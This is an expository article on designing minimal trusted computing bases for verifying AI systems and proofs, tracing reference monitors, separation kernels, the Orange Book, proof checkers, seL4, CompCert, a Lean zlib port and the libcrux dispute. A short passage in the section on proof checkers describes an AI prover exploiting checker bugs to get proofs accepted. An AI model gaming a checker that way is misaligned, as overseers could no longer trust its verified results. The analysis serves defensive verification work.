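# Designing a minimal trusted computing base for AI verification

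## Reference monitors and the origin of the trusted computing base

A trusted computing base is the set of parts of a system whose failure could make a guarantee about that system false. The term comes from American military computer security, where the guarantee was that no user of a shared computer could read a file above their clearance. Researchers who verify AI systems have adopted it because their guarantees also depend on parts that could fail. They verify a system by proving mathematically that it has a stated property, rather than by testing it on examples. The guarantee then depends on the wording of the property, the program that checks the proof, the compiler that translates that program, and the processor that runs it. If any of these is wrong, the proof may pass even though the property doesn't hold. All of them therefore belong to the trusted computing base, or trusted base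 for short, and designing a minimal one means leaving as little in it as the guarantee allows.

AI verification covers three kinds of guarantee. The first concerns a neural network as a mathematical function. For example, an image classifier might be guaranteed to keep its label for a given photograph as long as an attacker changes no pixel by more than a small amount. The second concerns what an AI system writes, and would let a mathematician accept a machine-written proof, or an engineer a machine-written program, without following it line by line. The third and most ambitious kind concerns AI systems that act in the world, and these guarantees are mostly proposals so far. A proof that an AI controller will never let the pressure in a reactor vessel pass a limit has to rely on a mathematical description of the vessel, called a world model, which then becomes part of the trusted computing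 base.

### The Anderson report

By the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs for it, but it had no safe way to allow this. It usually either cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine or paid for separate machines. The Air Force commissioned a study from a panel of specialists, and Anderson (1972) set out the panel's answer in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*.

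The panel took as its opponent a user with a valid account who writes programs meant to subvert the operating system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, rejects the argument that time-sharing systems were already secure because they had to protect themselves and their users from buggy programs. Their designers had planned for accidents, and defenses against accidents may have holes that only a determined programmer would find. Testing could not establish that a system was secure. So-called tiger teams had tried to break into systems to expose their flaws, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would have shown little, since the security of the system would remain unknown.

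The panel proposed a *reference monitor*. The proposal divides everything in the computer into subjects, which do things (users, and programs running on their behalf), and objects, which have things done to them (files, devices, areas of memory, other programs). A table has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object (read, write, execute, or nothing). The reference monitor checks every access by a subject to an object and allows it only if the table permits it. Anderson called the hardware and software that do this the reference validation mechanism. It had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be analyzed and tested completely.

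One commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III, met none of the requirements. The machine had a register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, and so acted as a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state where the hardware suspended the register's check, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system could itself be considered the mechanism, since it took over when the check was suspended, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Nor was the mechanism safe from tampering, for which Anderson cited the success of several penetration exercises as sufficient evidence.

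Under the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, any program that designers exempt from the monitor's checks becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Designers therefore cannot shrink the trusted base by omitting such a program from their description of it.

Anderson also considered what the monitor depended on. Certifying a system required proving that the abstract model was secure and then showing that the implementation matched it. Because other software translates the implementation into the code that runs, Anderson wanted either compilers and linkers certified free of hidden trap doors or an independent check of their output. The whole concept also assumed, as the report states under a separate heading, that the system identified its users correctly, physical security was adequate, the communication lines were secure,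 and the hardware worked.

It also describes an easier option for systems whose users can only query a database and cannot write programs. A monitor inside the query software is enough for these systems, even on the insecure machines of 1972, and securing only queries leaves less to examine. The remaining risk was a trap door planted by someone who had built the query software or the operating system under it, so a fair number of people still needed clearance.

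### Trusted processes and the separation kernel

Over the following decade, engineers moved the software part of the reference monitor out of the operating system and into one place, called a *security kernel*. They hoped that once somebody had proved the kernel secure, no other software would matter for security. Rushby (1981) argued in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that this had not happened.

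Military kernels enforced a rule called the star property, which forbids a program from writing to anything with a lower classification than its own, since it could leak secrets by doing so. This rule causes trouble for a program that queues files for a shared printer, which has to run at the highest level of secrecy because it reads files at every level. Deleting a file counts as writing, so the program can print a low-level file but cannot delete it afterwards, and used files pile up until somebody exempts the program from the rule. Designers called exempt programs *trusted processes*, and real systems had many. KSOS, a kernelized system of the period, needed them for printing, backups and parts of its network connection.

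By this time people already used "trusted computing base" for the kernel and the trusted processes together. Rushby objected that nobody knew what verifying the combination would involve. The existing models covered the kernel but gave no criteria for exempting a process from the kernel's rules. His example was the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Upward messages went through without review, while a human officer had to review downward ones. The Guard ran on the KSOS kernel, which permitted only upward flow, so downward messages went through trusted processes designed to bypass that restriction. Even a perfect proof of the kernel would not have covered this downward traffic, which was the dangerous kind, and verifying the trusted processes took far more resources than planned.

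Rushby's alternative starts from a system with no kernel, in which each user has a private computer connected by dedicated lines to a file server and a printer server. Physical separation provides most of the security, and each server that needs to be trusted has one concrete job with requirements that can be stated concretely. A *separation kernel* reproduces this arrangement inside a single processor. It gives each component an environment, which Rushby called a regime, that is indistinguishable to the component from a machine of its own, and it provides only the permitted lines of communication. The kernel leaves secrecy levels to the components.

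An encryption box sits between a computer and a network. Inside it, a "red" component handles unencrypted data on the computer's side, a "black" component handles the network's side, and a cipher device sits between them. Red also has to send some packet headers to black unencrypted, through a bypass. The red software is too large and complex to verify, so the design puts a small "censor" on the bypass to check that whatever passes has the form of a legitimate header. The censor is the only software in the design with a security-critical task. A modern proof checker has very nearly the same design, in which a small component checks the output of a large, untrusted one. The censor is weaker than a proof checker because red could still hide information in well-formed headers, and a simple censor only reduces that leak to an acceptable rate.

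If these components share one processor, the separation kernel joins the trusted base, and Rushby wanted a proof for it too. His method first cuts the permitted channels on paper. Where two regimes communicate through a shared object X, replace X by X1 in one regime's references and by X2 in the other's. If the regimes then turn out to be completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. Isolation comes down to six conditions, and two of them carry most of the idea. Let $f_R$ be the function that takes a state of the real machine to what the red regime sees of it, and $f_B$ the same for black. When the machine in state $s$ performs an operation $c$ on red's behalf, red's imaginary private machine must have an operation $r$ such that

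$$f_R(c(s)) = r(f_R(s)) \quad\text{and}\quad f_B(c(s)) = f_B(s).$$

On the left, the change visible to red is exactly the one its own machine would have made, and on the right, no change is visible to black. The other four conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had a working separation kernel that took up about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It was far smaller than GCOS III, though the two did very different jobs. Its builders kept it small mostly by leaving features out. It had no virtual memory and no scheduler, so each regime ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. They also excluded direct memory access, which lets devices reach memory without going through the processor's protection, and they needed special hardware to make up for the lost efficiency. A regime could keep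 the processor indefinitely, which the builders treated as a reliability problem outside the security claim.

Rushby foresaw the objection that the servers still depend on one another, and that it is very hard to work out what each must guarantee. He replied that a conventional kernelized system has the same interactions, but they are harder to see. This seems right, but it also means that a separation kernel moves much of the trust elsewhere and removes only some of it, since somebody still has to verify the file server. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) later proposed a three-layer base with the separation mechanism at the bottom. He still described ordinary security kernels as rather large, complex and unstructured.

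### The Orange Book, and two senses of trust

Meanwhile, the US government shifted from paying for the development of secure systems to evaluating the products that companies sold, as Lipner (2015) describes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. To guide these evaluations, the Department of Defense issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. According to *The Rainbow Books*, a collection of related government guides, it first appeared on 15 August 1983, and the department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its seven evaluation classes were explicitly for standalone computers.

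Many commercial products had no security kernel, so the Orange Book needed a term that also covered them. It defines the trusted computing base as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. This base may be a small part of a product built around a kernel, but nearly all of a product whose security was an afterthought. Nobody can exhaustively test an entire operating system, so products of the second kind could reach only the lower evaluation classes.

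Under the definition, correct enforcement depends solely on the mechanisms in the base and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. If an administrator enters the wrong clearance, even a flawless base can give a file to the wrong person without breaking any rule. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a government list of the changes between the two editions, shows two more relevant changes. In the documentation requirements for the higher classes, "tamperproof" became "tamper resistant", which is slightly weaker and probably more accurate. The preface also gained a remark that most components in the strongest products can be completely untrusted, which is the aim of a minimal trusted computing base.

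A trusted component is one that can break the guarantee if it fails, whether or not there is good reason to rely on it, while a trustworthy component is one that deserves that reliance. *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008), a blog post by microkerneldude, calls a system trusted once people use it for security- or safety-critical operations, and describes Orange Book evaluation as a way to make sure that such systems are fit for that use. Similarly, the brakes of a second-hand car are trusted as soon as someone drives it, even if no mechanic has checked whether they are trustworthy. An engineer can therefore improve a trusted base by removing components, so that their faults no longer matter, or by gathering evidence that the remaining ones work correctly.

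### From monitors to proof checkers

Much of this also applies to proofs, with a *prover* in place of the user's program and a *checker* in place of the monitor. The prover is whatever searches for a proof, such as a person, a solver or an AI model, and the checker is the program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. In proof assistants, which people use to write machine-checkable proofs, the checker is usually an inner part that is also called the *kernel*. The prover can be careless or impossible to understand, as long as the kernel is correct. The de Bruijn criterion, which requires a checking program small enough to verify by hand, is Anderson's size requirement applied to proof checkers.

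His other requirements also apply to proof assistants. The kernel is not always invoked if the proof assistant can record a theorem without passing it through the kernel, and it is not tamper-proof if a proof script can run code that alters the kernel's data. An AI prover poses the same threat as a malicious user, even without malice, because training that rewards a model for accepted proofs rewards it for anything the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit the checker's bugs. A checker that has caught mathematicians' honest mistakes for twenty years is in much the same position as a time-sharing system that has run buggy programs but never a hostile one.

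The analogy fails on timing, because a reference monitor enforces a policy at every access while the system runs, whereas a proof checker judges a single claim. If the monitor allows a bad access and a secret leaks, it can't undo the leak. A checker's users can run it overnight, run it again on other hardware, or give the same proof to an independently written checker, and they can withdraw the theorem if they find an error. But the verdict covers only the object that the checker examined. If developers retrain a network, the proof about its old weights is still correct but no longer describes the network in use. An AI system that acts in the world may therefore need both a proof checked beforehand and a monitor, in Anderson's sense, that checks whether the surroundings still match the proof's assumptions.

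### The vocabulary in a small example

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU unit (for "rectified linear unit") the fixed function leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Take a network with one input $x$, two such units and the output

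$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

A *specification* is the formal statement that the proof has to establish. Here, the specification is that $y$ is at most 1 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. This is true because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$.

A quick verifier might bound each unit's output separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This reasoning is correct but too loose to confirm the bound of 1. Such a verifier is *sound*, meaning that it accepts only claims that are true under the stated meaning of their symbols. It is not *complete*, because it fails to confirm some true claims. Soundness is the property that matters for a trusted base, because an unsound verifier can give users a false answer that they believe, whereas an incomplete one leaves them without an answer.

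A solver can prove more by splitting the problem into cases. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") does this for formulas that also contain arithmetic or other mathematical theories. To verify the network, the solver searches for a counterexample, an $x$ between −1 and 1 with $y > 1$. If $x \ge 0$, the second unit gives 0 and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x \le 0$, then $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. No counterexample exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Every further ReLU unit can double the number of cases, up to $2^n$ for $n$ units. Practical solvers are large and heavily optimised programs because they have to avoid checking most of these cases.

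Large, heavily optimised programs such as the solver have bugs. If the solver had reported a counterexample, anyone could have checked it by running the network on that input, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" gives no input to test. A *certificate* is evidence that the solver outputs with its answer so that a checker can confirm the answer without repeating the search. In this example, the certificate would list the two cases and the inequality that rules out $y > 1$ in each. A much simpler program could confirm that the cases cover every $x$ and that $y > 1$ is impossible in both. The trusted base would then no longer include the solver, but it would still include the specification. If someone's equipment fails at 0.9, a valid certificate for $y \le 1$ does not show that the equipment is safe.

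## What a guarantee about an AI system still trusts

The two-unit network had a short trusted base because it had no sensors and nobody's safety depended on it. The trusted base of a network in service is much longer. For example, an unmanned aircraft might carry a collision-avoidance network that takes five numbers: the distance $r$ to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing $\theta$ (positive if it is on the left), its relative heading, and the two speeds. The network scores five advisories, which are to carry on or to turn left or right, either weakly or strongly, and the aircraft follows the one with the highest score. The manufacturer claims that the network never advises a turn toward the intruder when the intruder is within 1,000 metres, and a solver has confirmed a formal version of this claim.

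### From the sentence to the machine

Anyone relying on the guarantee must first trust that the claim matches what the manufacturer meant. The engineers presumably wanted to prevent collisions and treated a turn toward the intruder as a sign of a dangerous network. But if the intruder is on the left and crossing to the right, the safest option may be a left turn that takes the aircraft behind the intruder, and the claim forbids that turn. A proof can't reveal this mistake because it starts from the claim, but simulated encounters or a conversation with a pilot might.

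Next comes the specification. Suppose it requires, for every input with $r \le 1000$ metres and $10^\circ \le \theta \le 90^\circ$, that

$$\max(s_{WL}, s_{SL}) < \max(s_{C}, s_{WR}, s_{SR}),$$

where the scores on the left belong to the weak and strong left turns, and those on the right belong to carrying on and the two right turns. A mirror-image statement covers intruders on the right. If the network's designers in fact counted bearings on the right as positive, the solver has shown that the aircraft never turns *away* from the intruder. Or a typing error could put the lower limit of the region above the upper one, so that the region is empty and the statement is true of every network. Proofs can catch some of these errors. An engineer can prove that the region contains at least one input, for instance, or that a deliberately bad network violates the statement. But nobody can prove that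 the formula means the same as the English sentence, because the sentence isn't a mathematical object.

This claim needs only a small world model, mostly about the sensors. If the true distance is 900 metres and the sensor reports 1,100, the network receives an input outside the region and the proof no longer applies. Engineers can assume less, for example that the sensor is never wrong by more than 200 metres, and verify the property for reported distances up to 1,200 metres. The weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but the 200-metre figure still comes from measurement. A claim that the two aircraft never collide would also need a model of how both move and what the intruder's pilot might do.

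The guarantee also depends on the mathematical model of the network. Many verifiers treat the network's sums as exact, but the computer on the aircraft rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, and rounding can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. A proof can remove this problem by modeling the rounding directly or by requiring a gap between the scores larger than any rounding error. Somebody also has to confirm that the weights in the proof are the ones on the aircraft.

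Before the solver starts, a converter must write the network and the opposite of the property as constraints. A counterexample exists if *either* left-turn score is at least as high as the other three. If the converter mistakenly requires both to be that high, the solver may report "unsatisfiable", which is correct for those constraints, even though a counterexample to the property exists. Engineers can remove most of this risk too by proving the converter correct or checking each of its outputs.

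The solver may be wrong. If it produces a certificate, the trust moves to the program that checks the certificate, and if that checker is proved correct, the trust moves to the kernel of the proof assistant that checked the proof. Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026, the proof assistant Lean's developers fixed one that, according to the release notes from Lean (2026), let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Proofs can make the trusted code very small, but it always includes the program that checks the last proof.

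The guarantee depends on the compilers used for both the checker and the network's code on the aircraft. It also depends on both programs' runtimes, the support code that a language adds to every program for jobs such as allocating memory. A compiler error that swapped two of the network's scores would make the aircraft turn the wrong way, even though the proof was still valid. Verified compilation can remove most of this risk. The guarantee also depends on the hardware that runs the compiled code. Designers can prove that a processor's design matches its instruction set, but not that the factory built a particular chip correctly or that radiation won't flip a bit in the stored weights.

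Every layer involves human review. Someone compared the formula with the sentence, accepted the figure of 200 metres, and confirmed that the build ran the proofs. A tired reviewer can miss a mistake, such as a wrong sign, at any of these points. Software can reduce how much reviewers have to read, but it cannot prove that a formal statement matches an informal aim.

### Adding up the risks

A guarantee of this kind is an implication: if the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ all hold, then the property $P$ holds. So $P$ can be false only if at least one assumption is false, and

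$$\Pr(P \text{ is false}) \le \Pr(\text{some } A_i \text{ is false}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(A_i \text{ is false}).$$

The last step is called the union bound. Adding the probabilities counts cases where two assumptions fail together twice, so the sum can overestimate the chance that at least one fails but can't underestimate it. The assumptions don't have to be independent, which is useful because a rushed team may well get both the world model and the specification wrong. One of the assumptions has to be that the checker accepts only valid proofs, since otherwise the implication might not hold.

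Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world model has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the specification 3%, and each of five lower layers (say the network model, the converter, the checker, the compiler and the hardware) 0.1%. The bound is then 5% + 3% + 0.5% = 8.5%. Making all five lower layers perfect would reduce it only to 8%, while halving the risk in the world model would reduce it to 6%.

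With these numbers, the chance that at least one assumption is false is between 5% and 8.5%. It is 5% if the other failures happen only when the model is also wrong, 8.5% if no two failures ever happen together, and about 8.3% if the failures are independent. The property may be less likely than that to be false, because a false assumption can be harmless. A sensor that is wrong by 300 metres does no damage if the network also gives good advice at those distances.

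Work on the lower layers is still worthwhile despite this arithmetic, because many guarantees share the same kernel and compiler. One repair there improves all of them, while a better sensor model helps one type of aircraft. The 0.1% for the checker might be reasonable for proofs that people wrote in good faith, but much too low for an AI prover that training has rewarded for every accepted proof. The sum also covers only the listed assumptions, and one that nobody thought of can still defeat the guarantee.

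### The inventories of seL4 and CompCert

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have published such a list for their own proofs. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the central theorem as *functional correctness*, which means that an abstract specification allows every behaviour of the kernel's code. The original proof covered the C source code and assumed a correct compiler. The developers later added an automatic comparison between the C code and the compiled binary, so the theorem now applies to the binary, and the only import step they trust is the one that brings the binary into the theorem prover.

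Comparing the compiled code with the proof's interpretation of C removed the compiler from the trusted base. It also removed the need to trust that this interpretation matches the C standard. If the compiler has a defect, the comparison usually fails and somebody repairs the defect. If the proof's interpretation of C contains the same defect, the comparison succeeds, and the rest of the proof takes the odd behaviour into account.

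The main remaining assumption is that the hardware behaves as the model describes. The model leaves out the boot process, the caches and the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recently used memory addresses. It covers devices and switching between programs only in outline. It does not represent time, so the proofs do not rule out timing attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The verification tools must also be sound. The security proofs add assumptions about how the system's access rights are set up, but the theorem prover can check those for each specific system.

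The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* states that users can avoid trusting the compiler and linker only on processor types that the binary comparison supports, and only with the right build settings. It also says that faults may remain in the cache handling, the hand-written assembly and the boot code, which people have reviewed by hand.

Testing also relies on assumptions, so such a list does not show that testing is safer. Klein and colleagues point out that testers assume that their inputs resemble the real ones and that the test equipment resembles the deployed machine. A TLB error, for example, comes from wrong data in a memory table, so tests could miss it even if they exercised every decision on every path through the code, as aviation certification demands for its most critical software.

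CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, requires trust in a different set of things. Its theorem guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, provided that the compiler finishes successfully and the source program has no undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour means operations to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where errors could still lead to wrong code, a question that earlier overviews had only touched on.

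An appendix to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), which describes an addition to CompCert, sets out the trusted parts:

- the logic of Coq, the proof assistant that checked the proof;
- the mechanism that turns the Coq program into the language OCaml, and OCaml's own compiler and runtime;
- the formal definition of C;
- the front end that translates ordinary C into CompCert's version of it;
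- a late step that expands some pseudo-instructions, such as memory copying, into real assembly code;
- agreement with other compilers about how compiled functions exchange data.

An engineer who uses CompCert for the aircraft's code replaces the entry "compiler" with six narrower entries, which seems worthwhile. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2011 study that tested compilers with random C programs and found errors in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), about control software for nuclear plants, cites similar tests in which CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of usual compilers. The platform's developers still treat the trusted base as a limit on what the proof guarantees, and they strictly avoid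 the CompCert extensions that the proof doesn't cover.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems that came with proofs. The researchers found the bugs by reading code and running tests, and some of them crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, which govern how the machines in a system exchange messages. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the file system, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

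Measuring a trusted base in lines of code would make that thin layer look unimportant. The cryptographic library HACL\* shows the same thing over a longer period. It contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs (about 1.3% of the size of the generated code), which handle details such as the order in which a processor stores bytes. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, and that users more commonly found bugs in the stubs.

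Counting lines is still useful for a checker that somebody intends to read in full, but it measures risk poorly. It treats a line that millions of people have run the same as one that nobody has tried on an unusual processor, and it misses omissions, such as a check that the programmer forgot. Many lines in a verified project also need no trust. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a project in which AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify a compiled encryption library for the messaging app Signal. Errors in the proofs don't matter as long as Lean's kernel catches them, but errors in the definitions of what each processor instruction does, which agents also drafted, could invalidate the result.

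### The AI-written zlib port

The compression library zlib is written in C, and attackers have exploited memory errors in it for decades. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to write a version in Lean, with proofs. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 sessions over two months. Lean's developers announced in a presentation that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, passed the test suite and proved the code correct.

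One of the main theorems concerns any data $x$ smaller than a gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). If $C$ compresses and $D$ decompresses, then

$$D(C(x)) = x.$$

No test suite could establish this for every $x$. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the code is correct, because a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The project has further proofs about parts of the compression format, and the test suite is evidence that the port is compatible with zlib. The theorem still doesn't cover what $D$ does with a file that $C$ never produced, which is what an attacker would send.

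*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April test of the port by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere.

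One bug was in the code for opening ZIP archives, a part nobody had written theorems about. An archive records the size of its contents, and the port tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the file's size. A 156-byte archive whose contents were recorded as several exabytes crashed the program.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$ bytes. If $n$ is $2^{64} - 1$, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then copies a file into those 23 bytes as if there were room for $2^{64} - 1$. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault, so it could affect programs unrelated to compression.

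Some programmers complained that the post's title implied that the proof was at fault for bugs outside it. They were right that neither bug contradicts the theorem, but people who install a verified program run the whole binary, so a crash in the archive reader affects them too. Fuzzing found no crashes or memory errors in the verified part, but the tools would not normally detect incorrect output, and Lean's type system prevents many memory errors even in programs without theorems. The fuzzing therefore supports the claim of memory safety much better than the claim that the port decompresses every file correctly.

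### The argument over libcrux

The dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, was less friendly. Cryspen had promoted the library as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". In February 2026 the auditing firm Symbolic Software, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a paper that reported several vulnerabilities and objected to the marketing.

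Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered a week later. He wrote that Cryspen had not verified all of libcrux and that its guarantees covered only the verified modules. Users also had to trust the Rust compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. He acknowledged a bug of his own in a fallback for one type of processor and another in an unverified wrapper, but said nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Cryspen was revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

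In Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, the firm replied with three errors. The clearest concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One step of it expands a small number $y$ of $d$ bits back to a larger range and rounds the result:

$$\mathrm{Decompress}_d(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

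Libcrux's formal specification had 1664, apparently copied from the neighbouring function, where it should have had $2^{d-1}$. For $d = 1$ and $y = 0$, it therefore gave 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of $d$ it lists, which slightly overstates the error because both give 0 for $d = 11$ and $y = 0$. The specification was still plainly wrong, but the Rust code that users run had the right constant.

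The specification of encryption was also missing a conversion step, so it added polynomials in two incompatible forms. The Rust code was again correct. The remaining error was a false lemma that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit.

The proof assistant should have rejected that lemma and failed to prove that correct code matched an incorrect specification. It did neither because the build settings made it accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. Developers could switch on the checks for modules that were slow to verify, but Symbolic Software found no script or automated run that did so. Cryspen's status table listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified. Skipping the checks violated Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, and a smaller or better kernel would not have helped.

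Bhargavan's statement is defensible if "verified code" means code that runs and has passed a proof, because none of the three findings shows such code giving a wrong answer. It is much harder to defend if the phrase covers everything Cryspen's table marked as verified, and users had little reason to read the table more narrowly.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which grew out of Symbolic Software's audit, brings the total to thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another of the nine was in the related library hpke-rs, where a 32-bit counter could wrap around to zero. The library would then reuse a number that must never repeat under the same key, which with some ciphers lets an attacker forge messages. An advisory recorded by GCVE credits Kobeissi with first reporting the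 overflow and lists a fix that uses a 64-bit counter.

Both sides had a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells audits and Cryspen sells verified software, but anyone can easily check the specification errors by hand. Later results from Symbolic Software (2026) were also more favorable to Cryspen, whose libcrux passed a March test of 15 widely deployed post-quantum implementations. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, and attributes the differences between the projects to how they document their scope and whether they run their proofs automatically. A trust manifest, which is shipped with a result and lists everything the result still assumes, would have had to include each module that libcrux's build accepted unchecked.

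## Proof objects checked by a small independent program

Anyone who doubted Cryspen's status table had to rerun Cryspen's own build, whose settings skipped some of the proofs. Developers can avoid this problem by saving each finished proof in a file, known as a *proof object*, that a separate program can check. The recipient can then check the proof with any program that reads the format, including one they wrote themselves, whatever produced it.

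### The de Bruijn criterion

In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for proof files. An Automath text spells out every step of an argument, which makes it tedious to write but lets a fairly simple program check it. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath and checked it by machine.

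The de Bruijn criterion, which Barendregt (1997) named in *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science*, requires developers to publish proof objects that a reasonably simple checker can verify, and to keep that checker simple enough for a person to verify by hand. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, uses a looser version, under which a proof assistant is sound as long as a small part of it, the kernel, is correct. The proof assistant HOL Light meets the looser version with a kernel of about 700 lines, although it stores no proofs and so has none to publish. Wiedijk also counts Coq as meeting it, although Coq's kernel then had about 14,000 lines, which is probably too many for a person to verify by hand.

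Even HOL Light's 700-line kernel may contain bugs. Wiedijk estimates that production software has around two bugs per thousand lines, so the kernel would have one or two if it were ordinary code. *On Kernel Size*, a set of online notes, calculates that a program must be no longer than about 441 lines to be a candidate for "bug free", but it assumes 20 bugs per thousand lines, which would mean nearly nine bugs in a program of that length. A checker must be small for a person to realistically look for its bugs, but its size alone doesn't show that it is correct.

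Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines receiving files from a person who says they prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He splits the problem into two questions: whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated formal system, and whether the statement they derive is Fermat's Last Theorem. Independent checkers can answer the first question, but the second requires somebody to read the statement and every definition it uses. Libcrux had problems of both kinds, a false lemma that could never have had a valid derivation and a wrong decompression constant that made the specification describe a different function. Pollack also concedes that machine checking depends on facts about the physical world, such as whether the computer works, and thinks informal mathematics doesn't.

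People rarely exchange proof objects. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) points out that Coq users download each other's source files and recompile them, and use the compiled files mostly to load libraries faster. The recipient therefore runs the large, untrusted part of the proof assistant as well as the kernel. This is harmless if the source comes from a colleague, but it gives a hostile author many more ways to interfere than a plain proof object would.

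### A proof as a term

Automath and many later systems treat a proposition as a type. In a programming language, a type such as "whole number" describes a collection of values, and a compiler checks that a function which expects a whole number never receives text. The values of a proposition are its proofs, and a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, a program only has to confirm that an expression, or *term*, has the type its author claims.

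Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a checker on this principle. It uses LF, a notation in which users first declare the rules of a logic and then write proofs in it. Let $\mathsf{pf}(A)$ be the type of proofs of $A$. The rules for implication are

$$\mathsf{intro}_{A,B} : (\mathsf{pf}(A) \to \mathsf{pf}(B)) \to \mathsf{pf}(A \Rightarrow B)$$

$$\mathsf{elim}_{A,B} : \mathsf{pf}(A \Rightarrow B) \to \mathsf{pf}(A) \to \mathsf{pf}(B).$$

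The first turns a function on proofs into a proof of the implication. The second takes a proof of the implication and a proof of $A$ and returns a proof of $B$.

Take the theorem "A implies (B implies A)". An informal proof would assume A, then assume B, and then observe that A holds by the first assumption. As a term, with $\lambda p$ meaning "the function that takes $p$ and returns", this becomes

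$$\mathsf{intro}_{A,\,B \Rightarrow A}\big(\lambda p{:}\mathsf{pf}(A).\ \mathsf{intro}_{B,A}(\lambda q{:}\mathsf{pf}(B).\ p)\big).$$

The checker needs three typing rules for this term. A variable has the type that the term gave it when introducing it. If the body of a function has type $T$ when its variable has type $S$, the function has type $S \to T$. And if $f$ has type $S \to T$ and $a$ has type $S$, then $f(a)$ has type $T$. The checker works from the inside outward:

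| Line | Term | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ | $\mathsf{pf}(A)$ | variable |
| 2 | $\lambda q.\,p$ | $\mathsf{pf}(B) \to \mathsf{pf}(A)$ | function, from line 1 |
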